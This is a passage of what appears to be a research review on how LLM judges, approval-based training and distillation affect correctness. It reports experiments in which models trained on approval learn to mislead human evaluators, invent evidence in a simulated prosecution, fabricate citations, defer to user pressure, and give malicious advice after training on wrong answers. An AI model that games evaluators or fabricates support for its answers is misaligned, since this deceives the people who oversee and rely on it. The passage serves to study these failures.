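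Mittal and Arike planted subtler errors, this time within the argument. They started with 450 mathematical solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. In each solution, a language model replaced one middle step with a plausible but invalid version, for example by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". Three judges first assessed just the altered step, with the preceding steps as context, and then looked for an error in the whole solution. They also assessed the original solutions, to measure false alarms.

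| Judge | Invalid steps accepted | Valid steps rejected | Invalid step correctly located in full solution | Sound solutions flagged as faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.3% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.3% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 8.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted the fewest invalid steps, partly because it rejected so many valid ones. On full solutions, the judges reported an error in 88% to 94% of the altered versions and in 40% to 55% of the sound ones. A test that contains only flawed reasoning can therefore make a judge that often rejects sound reasoning seem more accurate than it is.

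These judges missed far fewer errors than those in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, probably because the planted errors were easier to find. Each invalid step contradicted the steps around it, whereas a strong model's own mistake tends to carry through the rest of the solution. Errors in words were harder to catch than errors in symbols. When o4-mini accepted an invalid step, its explanation tended to contain phrases such as "directly follows" but no check of the step.

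The judges also had trouble detecting missing steps, as did the people in the study by Park and colleagues. When Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the middle steps from each solution, the judges still gave average completeness scores of 2.9 to 3.3 out of 4. GPT-4.1 gave an average of only 2.2 when it could see the original solution and which steps were missing. There were no human scores for comparison, and a competent reader may have been able to supply some of the deleted steps.

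Combining judges may help, because the three often missed different errors. Mittal and Arike estimate that the three together could catch more than 98% of the invalid steps. But if one objection is enough to reject a step, the false alarms also add up. Judges may also be less independent than they seem. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

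### When a model has to defend its own answer

*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested whether models abandon their own answers when a user disagrees. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions and then received a rebuttal based on a different model's answer. In each case, exactly one of the original answer and the rebuttal was right.

| Form of rebuttal | Wrong rebuttals adopted | Right rebuttals adopted |
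|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| Part of the reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% |
| Full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| Casual assertion ("The answer should be C") | 75.7% | 92.9% |

Fuller reasoning made the models much more likely to adopt wrong rebuttals, but it increased their adoption of right ones even more. The gap between the two adoption rates grew from about 15 to 21 points, so the models gained some useful information from the reasoning. The casual assertion was the most persuasive even though it offered no reasons, which suggests that deference to the user can matter more than argument.

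Models were more discerning when they saw both answers side by side and had to choose one. They picked the wrong challenger in about 31% of cases and the right one in about 56%. This matters for debate and other methods that ask a model to weigh competing arguments, because a model may defer less to an argument that does not come from a user.

Models also seem to resist pressure better if they can reason before replying. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that reasoning generally made models less likely to give in, though they sometimes gave in anyway and wrote a misleading justification. On one set of questions in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), Qwen3-32B changed its answer under pressure 12.0% of the time with its reasoning mode on and 30.1% with it off. In about half of the cases where it gave in with reasoning on, its trace had still reached the right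 answer, so comparing a model's verdict with its trace could catch some of these errors.

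## Can training on approval make a model more convincing without making it more correct?

Training on approval can make a model more convincing without making it more correct if the evaluator is bad at telling right answers from wrong ones and the model still gets many answers wrong. It is much less clear how often ordinary training meets these conditions. The best-known experiment with people used a reward model that never saw the text it needed to judge the answers. When other researchers supplied the text and made some further changes, training made the model more accurate instead.

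### When approval rewards persuasion

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* distinguishes three rewards. The first is correctness, which developers want but which can take several experts with no time limit to establish. The second is human judgement, which developers can collect, though often from hurried people who can be swayed by length or flattery. The third is the proxy, the score used in training, which usually comes from a reward model that tends to share those weaknesses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the same chain for uncritical agreement with users, tracing how preference data biases the reward towards agreement and how that changes the model's behaviour.

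A model can exploit its proxy reward without misleading anyone. One summarisation model, rewarded by a simple automatic score, learned to write barely readable summaries, and a developer who reads a few of them will notice the problem. Unintended sophistry arises only if the behaviour that raises the proxy reward also misleads people.

Simple arithmetic shows when persuasion pays. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, splits an evaluator's approval rate into a part that comes from right answers and a part that comes from wrong ones:

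approval = accuracy × share of right answers accepted + (1 − accuracy) × false acceptance rate

Suppose a model is right half the time, and its evaluator accepts 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. The approval rate is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%. If accuracy rises by 10 points, approval rises by only 3, because correcting a wrong answer raises its chance of acceptance by only 30 points. If the wrong answers instead become more convincing, so that the evaluator accepts 60% of them, approval rises by 5 points.

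For a model that is right 90% of the time, ten more points of accuracy still add 3 points of approval, but getting the evaluator to accept wrong answers 10 points more often adds only 1, because just 10% of the answers are wrong. Accuracy also adds more approval when the evaluator is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and adds none when the evaluator accepts both equally often.

Training on approval puts some pressure on even accurate models to be persuasive, because a persuasive style can raise approval of correct answers as well as wrong ones. A style that raises approval of every answer by 10 points raises average approval by 10 points, however accurate the model is.

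Zhou tested the mechanism with small open models and school arithmetic. Qwen3-4B wrote answers, judged them without an answer key, and then trained on the difference between the accepted and rejected answers. Zhou deliberately held accuracy down to 21% by requiring a format that left no room for reasoning. At the start, the model accepted about 96% of its right answers and 65% of its wrong ones. At those rates, a one-point increase in the share of wrong answers accepted would raise overall approval by 0.79 points, while a one-point increase in accuracy would raise it by only 0.31. Training raised approval from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

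Training changed the answers as well as the judge. When Zhou kept the original model as a fixed judge, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written afterwards. The acceptance rate also rose for judges from other developers, from 48% to 57% for a Llama model and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model. In a control run that rewarded agreement with the answer key, accuracy rose by three points and the gap between approval and accuracy hardly changed.

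When Zhou let the models reason before answering, they were right 76% to 88% of the time, and approval exceeded accuracy by only 9 to 13 points. This is mildly reassuring about reasoning models, which get most routine problems right. But they make more mistakes on problems at the edge of their ability, so there they again have an incentive to make wrong answers convincing.

### The first experiment with people

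Zhou's evaluators were all language models, but Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had already tested the mechanism on people in 2024, in the experiment that introduced the term "unintended sophistry". They trained two models with about 7 billion parameters, LLaMA-2-7B to answer reading-comprehension questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B to write programs. Neither was a reasoning model of the current kind. The reading model gave its answer before arguing for it, and the programming model wrote only the program.

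Each reading question had two possible answers and concerned a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word pieces). The researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots' replies, and the other on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages. For programming, evaluators in a pilot study typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward matched human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts matched another's (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

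The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers through the freelancing website Upwork, and 10 students who knew Python. Readers had the passage and three minutes per question, while programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Each group judged the model's outputs on 250 questions, from both before and after training, without knowing which version had written them.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | False acceptance rate | Evaluators' error rate |
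|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which discusses the experiment, reports a change of −1.8 points under the general reward model. Under the task-specific reward model, readers choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

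Wen and colleagues calculated false acceptance rates only on questions that both versions of a model had answered wrongly, so harder questions can't explain the rise. Error rates went up for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain it either. The programming result is the least certain statistically (p = 0.049), as one would expect with ten evaluators. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain that result, because those evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and ran more tests on them.

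According to the evaluators' comments, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other before it was trained. After training, its arguments were consistent, and it invented evidence that readers found authoritative, such as statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing. Wrong programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the tests that evaluators wrote. One passed all of the evaluators' tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests for that problem, while the program written before training had passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

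As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. These models became more accurate and, when they were wrong, misled people far less often. This suggests that faults in the proxy caused the harm, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The control does not show whether those faults resemble the ones in ordinary training.

### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) had planned to build on this experiment but found serious problems in its code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the reward models for the reading task received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the story. Without the story, the reward models had almost no basis for rewarding correctness and could only reward arguments that sounded right. In terms of the formula, the evaluator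 accepted right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate.

The model in training was hardly better informed, because the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still had enough information to answer the question, it said no for 86% to 88% of them. The model could seldom work out the right answer, so training gave it little incentive to try. In the critics' own runs of the original code, trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time and then argued for it.

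Chandna and colleagues then changed the setup for the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, asked for the reasoning before the answer, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49%, roughly chance, to 72%. (According to an appendix, accuracy rose from 36% to 70%, and many early answers ran out of space before reaching a conclusion.) Reward and accuracy rose together, the opposite of the original finding.

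The rerun covered only one of the three setups, changed several things at once, and used no human judges. A model that is right 72% of the time could still defend its remaining errors more convincingly than before, but the rerun did not measure this.

Another run by the critics also complicates their explanation. They kept the new model and instructions but went back to the shortened stories and the reward model that did not receive them. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the model needed the full stories to learn to answer correctly. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, even though both main faults were present. The missing text therefore cannot be the whole cause of the original decline, although Chandna and colleagues write in their summary that it is. This run also does not rule out sophistry, which requires only that people approve more answers while correctness stays the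 same.

The original researchers replied that they had limited the information by design. Wen told the critics that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. In a statement, the team added that popular training software often truncates text, that companies without the largest budgets may have the same problem, and that hiding the passage imitates the situation of raters who have no time to check a long document. They still maintain that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accept that intention is a matter of degree.

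This defence is only partly convincing. Human judges in the earlier work had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations, and Wen and colleagues gave their own evaluators the passage. A reward model without the text cannot look up a quotation, as even a hurried reader can. The defence also does little to justify hiding most of the story from the model answering the questions. The 2024 paper mentions neither restriction and presents the training as standard practice.

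Despite the criticism, one important finding still holds: readers who had the passage accepted far more wrong answers after training. A model can therefore learn persuasion from a reward that doesn't depend on the truth, and then persuade people who are able to check its answers. The criticism also affects the programming result less, because the reward came from real tests. However, the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, and nobody has rerun that part with these faults fixed. The programming result also concerns an error in an automatic check more than an error in human approval.

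Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on feedback from their users. But they doubt that the experiment is good evidence about ordinary training on hired raters' judgments.

Other work on approval training finds similar pressures but has not repeated the test on people. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%, but also increased misleading language. On questions about politics, weasel words became about 10% more frequent and unverified claims about 4% more frequent. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against reasoning judges scored well by learning to write outputs that exploit judges, and these outputs also scored well on a widely used benchmark.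 Neither result shows whether readers came to believe more wrong answers.

### Making persuasion the goal

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used a proxy with no connection to correctness. They built a game from 1,221 criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One model, as prosecutor, had three turns to convince a second model, as juror, that the defendant was guilty. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of guilt, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

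Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count the claims that the prosecutor invented. Against a sceptical juror, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B invented about one claim per trial before training and more than six after 100 training steps. In a trial held before 1914, a trained model cited a surveillance video from a pub. Even so, jurors who started at a 10% probability of guilt ended, on average, at about 96%.

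The behavior carried over to games the models had not trained on, in which they played a house seller or a nutritionist. In these games, the number of claims Qwen3-8B fabricated more than doubled.

Training also made the models worse at recognising fabrications. The researchers collected invented claims from the start, middle and end of training, then asked versions of the model from each stage whether the claims matched the evidence. Later versions wrongly accepted more of the same claims, especially when asked in the middle of the trial. Yet any given version could recognise claims invented late in training more easily than those invented early. The models were producing cruder fabrications and noticing fewer of them, so some of the fabrication may have been error rather than deceit.

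Wei and colleagues tried several remedies. They listed 31 legitimate and 11 forbidden tactics in the prosecutor's instructions, trained the prosecutor beforehand on examples that used no forbidden tactics, and reduced its reward for each forbidden tactic it used. The table shows how much the average number of forbidden tactics per game fell.

| Remedy | When measured | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
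| Instructions | Before reinforcement learning | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| Instructions and the model's own clean examples | Before reinforcement learning | 19.2% | 27.2% |
| Instructions and GPT-5.4-mini's clean examples | Before reinforcement learning | 45.1% | 16.4% |
| Instructions and a penalty | After 200 steps | 56.7% | 55.3% |
| Instructions, GPT-5.4-mini's examples and a penalty | After 200 steps | 72.1% | 60.5% |

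Without a penalty, the benefits of instructions and clean examples faded as reinforcement learning went on. In some reasoning traces, the model correctly listed the forbidden tactics just before using them. The penalty's effect lasted, but it worked better against coercion, such as telling the juror what to believe, than against distortion and invention. It also made the models less persuasive than those trained on the juror's belief alone. Models taught to detect fabrications became almost perfect at it but barely changed their tactics, so ignorance was not the main reason they kept inventing evidence.

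The same model counted the forbidden tactics, played the juror and applied the penalty, so the prosecutors may have learned to avoid detection. It is somewhat reassuring that doctoral students agreed with 95% of the model's verdicts on 30 transcripts, some of them from models trained with the penalty.

This experiment rewarded fabrication more than ordinary training does. A rater comparing two answers to a question will often prefer the correct one, so training on approval gives at least some reward for accuracy. The prosecutor always had to argue for guilt, and its reward depended only on securing a conviction, although its instructions also asked for honesty. The researchers also told the juror that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. The results are therefore a warning about models trained to sell or negotiate, but weaker evidence about models trained to answer questions. They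 also come from small models facing a simulated juror.

### Fake citations

Fake citations are a natural place to look for unintended sophistry in released models. They make an answer look supported, and an evaluator who does not check them may reward them as much as real ones. Naboulsi (2026) tested this idea in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, registering the hypotheses and analysis in advance to avoid choosing predictions to fit the results.

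Naboulsi put 900 questions about US case law, academic research and medicine to twelve open models from three families. Each family included a base model and versions from three successive stages of further training. A third of the questions concerned well-known sources, a third concerned real but obscure ones, and a third had no genuine source. On the obscure questions, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for fully trained ones.

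A request for sources made the difference much larger.

| Models | Fabrication with a neutral prompt | Fabrication when asked for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| After further training | 34.2% | 73.7% |

Longer answers do not explain this. When Naboulsi asked trained models for answers of similar length without mentioning sources, their fabrication rate was about 28 points lower than when the prompt asked for citations. Base models seldom cited anything, so their low fabrication rates are not a sign of honesty. One base model gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for its fully trained version.

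The main registered prediction about training failed. Naboulsi reasoned that if rewards had trained models to fabricate, fabrication should rise most steeply on obscure questions, where a real source exists but the model probably can't recall it. The rise was no steeper on those questions than on questions about well-known sources. With twelve models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. After Naboulsi added three more models, which raised the chance to 83%, the estimated difference was slightly in the opposite direction from the prediction.

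The timing is also evidence against approval as the main cause. Most of the increase appeared after the first stage of further training, in which models imitate example answers and receive no reward. The next stage, which trains on preferences between answers, added less, and the last stage added nothing measurable. Models may have learned from the examples to follow instructions, even when asked for sources they don't have.

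Naboulsi showed that a careless reward would favour the trained models. A simple scoring model based only on surface features of the citations scored the fully trained model's answer higher in 86% of pairs. This fell to 52% among pairs with the same number of citations, so the scorer was rewarding the number of citations, not a more scholarly appearance.

The exact fabrication rates are uncertain because an automated judge decided most of the cases. When Naboulsi checked a sample by hand, about a fifth of the citations the judge had labeled fabricated were not fabricated, and the judge had missed about a fifth of the actual fabrications. The study did not test whether readers believed the fake sources and included no closed commercial models. Naboulsi's answer to the title question is "possibly, but not proven". Settling it would require training otherwise identical models with and without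 a reward for citing sources that nobody checks.

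## Does it matter if the reasoning a model learns from is wrong?

Training a model on mostly sound reasoning with a slip or two often does little harm to the accuracy of its final answers. Reasoning that is wrong throughout does lower accuracy, and some reasoning that ends in the right answer can too. Training on deliberately wrong material can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects, which a mathematics test would not reveal.

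### What the usual filter removes

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate reasoning traces written by a teacher model. The usual filter keeps only traces that end in the right answer, without checking the steps. Some pipelines also check the steps. *Learning from Diverse Reasoning Paths with Routing and Collaboration* (2025), for example, also uses a judge model to remove traces with invented or spurious steps.

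An unfiltered collection keeps everything the teacher wrote, so if the teacher fails on half the problems, half of the student's examples end in a wrong answer. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) treats filtering as a weakness because it discards what the student could learn from the teacher's mistakes about how reasoning fails. Its method joins wrong and right attempts with short reflections, and it worked better than ordinary filtering.

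### Training on nothing but wrong answers

Yu and colleagues ran a harsher test than leaving the filter out. They had Qwen3-4B write 16 traces for each of 3,000 mathematics problems and sorted the 48,000 results by final answer. This gave 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 incorrect ones. They then trained one copy of each student on the correct traces only and another on the incorrect traces only. These are the average scores on five mathematics benchmarks with the standard training objective:

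| Student | Before training | Trained on correct traces | Trained on incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% |

The 97.7% of accuracy mentioned earlier covers these students and a second training objective, but it includes what the students could already do before this training. Training on incorrect traces kept 94.7% of the improvement itself. On general knowledge, science and programming tests, scores from the two kinds of training differed by about a point on average.

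The teacher wrote these traces with its extended reasoning switched off, so they were fairly short, about 1,300 tokens. When the researchers switched extended reasoning on, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 46.5% after training on correct traces and 44.4% after training on incorrect ones. So the result roughly holds for the long traces that reasoning models produce.

The comparison slightly favours the incorrect traces, because there were 16% more of them and they probably came from harder problems, which a teacher gets wrong most often. The errors may have done some damage that the additional traces and harder problems offset.

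Yu and colleagues also added incorrect traces to a small set of correct ones. A student trained on 512 correct traces scored 20.4%, and adding five incorrect traces for every correct one raised the score to 26.4%. The larger set had six times as many examples, so the experiment does not show that incorrect traces help as much as the same number of additional correct ones. Adding incorrect traces helped less when there were more correct ones to start with.

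The researchers attribute this to students learning a way of working rather than facts. Their example is the product 8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 × … × 2008/2004, where almost everything cancels to leave 502. The incorrect trace simplifies each fraction, sees that neighbouring terms cancel and writes out the product, but it starts counting at 2 instead of 1 and gets 503/2. A student that imitates this trace still practises finding and using the pattern.

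Two further tests support this account. In the first, Qwen3-4B-Base improved by 21.5 points on the problems whose wrong solutions it had studied, compared with 23.3 points after training on correct traces. If it had memorised the content of the wrong traces, it should have done badly on those problems. In the second, the researchers trained larger students only on problems the students could already solve at least seven times out of eight. These students improved about as much on the benchmarks as students trained on 3,000 random problems, although their examples contained few answers they did not know.

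Dacheng Li and colleagues had already argued in February 2025 that the structure of a trace matters more than its content. That May, in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) cited successful distillation from "noisy and wrong" traces as evidence that such training mostly draws out abilities a model already has. Later experiments have shown more clearly how wrong the traces can be and still be useful for training.

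### How wrong can the traces be?

*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of training example: solutions written by people, model-written traces with right answers, and model-written traces with wrong answers. The model-written traces in the table came from Gemma-2-27B, which is much larger than the student models. The table shows the best accuracy each student reached during training.

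| Task and student | Human-written solutions | Model traces, wrong answers | Model traces, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K), Gemma-2-2B | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K), Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH), Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP), Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 45% | 47% |
| Countdown, Gemma-2-2B | none available | 16% | 36% |

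These student models learned more from a model's wrong traces than from people's correct solutions. In arithmetic, wrong traces even beat correct ones, but only by one or two points and with sets of just 594 examples. In Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target, correct traces were about twice as good as wrong ones. A single bad operation ruins a Countdown solution, so there is less to learn from a failed attempt.

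Chandra and colleagues think the model-written traces worked better because their style was closer to the students' own. At the start of training, the students predicted the human solutions much less well than the model-written ones. Training on Gemma-2-27B's paraphrases of the human solutions to the competition problems, instead of the originals, raised the 2B student's accuracy from 17% to 20% and a 9B student's from 30% to 37%. The 9B student did better with these paraphrases than with model-written traces that had right answers (34%).

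Familiar style is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because paraphrasing made the human solutions only slightly more predictable. Paraphrasing may also have helped in other ways, such as making the steps clearer. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) also reports that student models predicted traces from DeepSeek-R1 more easily than those from gpt-oss-120b, yet did worse on reasoning benchmarks after training on the DeepSeek-R1 traces. Those traces branched into more alternatives, and the students learned this inefficient pattern.

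To find how much bad reasoning a model can tolerate in its training data, Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B write thoroughly flawed reasoning traces, with made-up formulas and false lemmas. They mixed these with correct traces in different proportions and trained Gemma-2-2B on each mixture.

| Share of thoroughly flawed traces | Accuracy on competition mathematics |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
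| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

The researchers describe 25% flawed traces as tolerable because the student still did slightly better than when trained on human-written solutions. But that share of flawed traces removed almost half of the benefit of training, compared with the untrained student, which solved 12% of the problems. At 75% there was no benefit left, and at 100% the student did worse than with no training.

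Training on ordinary wrong traces, which the teacher produced while trying to solve the problem, gave 19%, while training on the thoroughly flawed traces gave 8%. Every trace in both sets ended in a wrong answer, so the quality of the steps made a large difference that checking final answers would not detect.

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) also found serious damage when they planted errors in training data, in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*. They altered one equation in human-written solutions to GSM8K problems and usually carried the wrong result through to the end. They varied the kind of error, its position and the share of altered examples, producing 361 versions of the training data. A model with one billion parameters scored 43.6% after training on the original solutions and 13.8% on average when every example was altered. An error in the first equation lowered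 accuracy more than one in the last.

The traces were very different, which may explain why this looks inconsistent with the results of Yu and colleagues. A GSM8K solution is only a few lines long, so an error that carries through can spoil most of it, while an error in a trace of 1,300 tokens may leave most of the work intact.

### Right answers that make bad lessons

When a teacher model can't solve a problem, the developer sometimes shows it the answer and asks for reasoning that leads there. The resulting trace passes the usual filter because its answer is correct. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how training on such traces affects a student model.

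In one experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote reasoning traces for 935 mathematics problems, once without the answer and once with the answer and an instruction to reach it. Only traces with correct answers were kept, and a separate copy of Qwen3-8B was trained on each set. The copy trained on the unaided traces scored 95.1% on MATH-500, almost the same as before training. The other copy scored 78.9%, which is 16.2 points lower. On the much harder AIME competition problems, the first copy scored 71.7% and the second 44.4%.

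The difference came mainly from how the traces used the answer. A teacher that knows the answer tends to state it early and then justify it. The answer appeared within the first fifth of the reasoning in 47.4% of these traces, compared with 26.6% of the unaided ones. The student trained on them learned to do the same, but it has no answer to work towards on a new problem. It wrote longer traces than the other student and more often ran out of space before giving an answer.

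Several controls support this explanation. The traces written with the answer in view were shorter, but a student trained on unaided traces cut to the same length still scored 95.0%. In the 438 traces that stated the answer early, the researchers deleted the one line where it first appeared, typically about 1.4% of the text. This recovered 24.6 of the 29.8 points the student had lost by training on these traces. When the teacher saw the answer but was told to derive it before stating it, the student scored 90.7%.

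The damage depends on the task. Students lost about nine points on programming tests but nothing measurable on two sets of multiple-choice questions, where they had to pick an option rather than derive a result. The damage also depends on the student. Qwen3-8B was already so good at these problems that training could lower its score much more than raise it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started at 79.6% and rose to 89.7% when trained on unaided traces, but only to 82.4% when trained on the other traces.

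This difference in starting point helps reconcile the study with that of Yu and colleagues. They mostly trained base models, which had not yet learned to reason at length and could benefit from almost any reasonable demonstration. A model that already reasons well needs demonstrations at least as good as its own reasoning.

Showing the teacher the answer only when it fails is less harmful, but not clearly beneficial. Lee and colleagues found that it still lowered the student's score by 4.0 points. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* instead had the teacher revise its failed attempt after seeing the answer. On a multiple-choice benchmark, students trained this way averaged 52.5%, compared with 51.6% for students trained on the original traces. The difference disappeared with a smaller limit on the length of the students' reasoning. Students did worse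 when the teacher saw the answer to every problem, so showing the teacher answers can lower scores on multiple-choice tests too.

### Is filtering unnecessary?

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their incorrect traces were nearly correct, with a late arithmetic slip or a miscounted index. Their results therefore show that models can tolerate small errors in the traces they learn from. They don't show that models can tolerate bad reasoning, or that developers can stop filtering.

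Sorting traces by their final answer is also a crude way to separate good reasoning from bad. Chandra and colleagues read ten traces with right answers and ten with wrong answers from each of two models. Six of the wrong-answer traces from the first model and seven from the second had only minor problems. Four of the right-answer traces from the first model and two from the second were fundamentally flawed.

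In one of their examples, the problem is to find how many four-course programmes a student can choose from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, if English and at least one mathematics course are compulsory. The trace counts the three programmes that contain both mathematics courses, then counts the same three twice more. It gets 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, which happens to be the right answer, so the filter keeps the trace.

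Automatic checkers may also have marked some right answers wrong, which would make the incorrect collection look more useful than it is. Together, these faults mean that comparing traces by final answer understates how much the quality of reasoning matters. They are a reason to keep filtering and to filter the steps better.

The content of traces can matter a great deal when someone deliberately spoils it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes a way to rewrite traces so that competitors cannot use them to copy a model. A small student model scored 74.9% on GSM8K after training on the original traces and 13.6% after training on the rewritten ones.

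Misra and colleagues make a stronger case for relaxing the filter when reinforcement learning follows. After they trained their 361 damaged students with correct rewards, accuracy returned to about 60%, practically the same as for the student that began with sound solutions. The worst finished 1.8 points behind that student. A student's accuracy after imitation had no measurable relationship with its final accuracy.

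Imitation still helped, but mainly by teaching a format. Without imitation, reinforcement learning brought the model to 35.0%. When the model first imitated eight three-line examples with absurd sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, it reached 69.3%. It reached only 60.7% after imitating thousands of sound solutions, perhaps because the longer training had made it less likely to explore other methods. These tests counted the model as right if either of two attempts was correct.

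This recovery needs a reliable answer key, and Misra and colleagues showed it only for one small model on school arithmetic. Their result is also about final answers, as are the main results of Yu and Chandra, and a student model can match another's score while reasoning less soundly. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), a medical audit, found that distillation raised the share of faulty steps from 22.1% to 37.5% even on questions the model answered correctly both before and after.

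### Accuracy on familiar problems is not robustness

Training on bad traces can leave a weakness that appears only on harder problems. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used artificial school mathematics problems for which a program can check every step. The researchers trained small models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23. Some models learned from sound traces. For others, the researchers scrambled the opening sentences of each trace or replaced the trace with one from an unrelated problem.

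| Training traces | Accuracy, up to 15 operations | Accuracy, 23 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 100.0% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 27.8% |
| Swapped with another problem's trace | 81.7% | 17.4% |
| No trace, answer only | 87.6% | 17.7% |

The model scored 82% with traces that belonged to other problems, but it did better with no trace at all. Always answering zero would score about 15% on these problems. Most of the model's successes were on short problems, and it did barely better than guessing on long ones. Scrambling 30% of the sentences lowered accuracy only slightly on familiar problems but halved it on the hardest.

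Light damage did no harm in either test. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that corrupting 5% to 20% of the reasoning steps in an artificial task barely changed the accuracy of Qwen3-4B. But the models in Puduppully and colleagues' study reproduced the scrambled text, so none of their traces was a valid derivation or useful to a reader, even when the answer was right.

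Wrong traces can even help a model with unfamiliar tasks. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on mathematics traces and then tested it in other subjects. Traces with right answers improved its mathematics but helped only a little with other kinds of reasoning, while traces with wrong answers gave broader gains.

Another kind of robustness is the ability to recover after a mistake. *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-4B had to continue solutions that began with one planted error. The model reached the right answer 20% of the time before training, 19% after reinforcement learning on ordinary problems, and 24% after training that included flawed openings. Including the flawed openings did not lower its accuracy on ordinary problems.

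In that experiment, the model earned its reward by reaching the right answer despite the errors, and it did not learn to imitate them. Whether flawed reasoning helps or harms a model therefore depends partly on whether training teaches the model to copy the errors or to overcome them.

### When wrong lessons spread

Training on wrong content can also affect what a model does in other areas. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on wrong advice has the same effect.

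Researchers at OpenAI created 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question they had GPT-4o write a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each set and asked them 44 unrelated questions. One copy trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked how to make money quickly. Copies trained on correct answers showed no such change.

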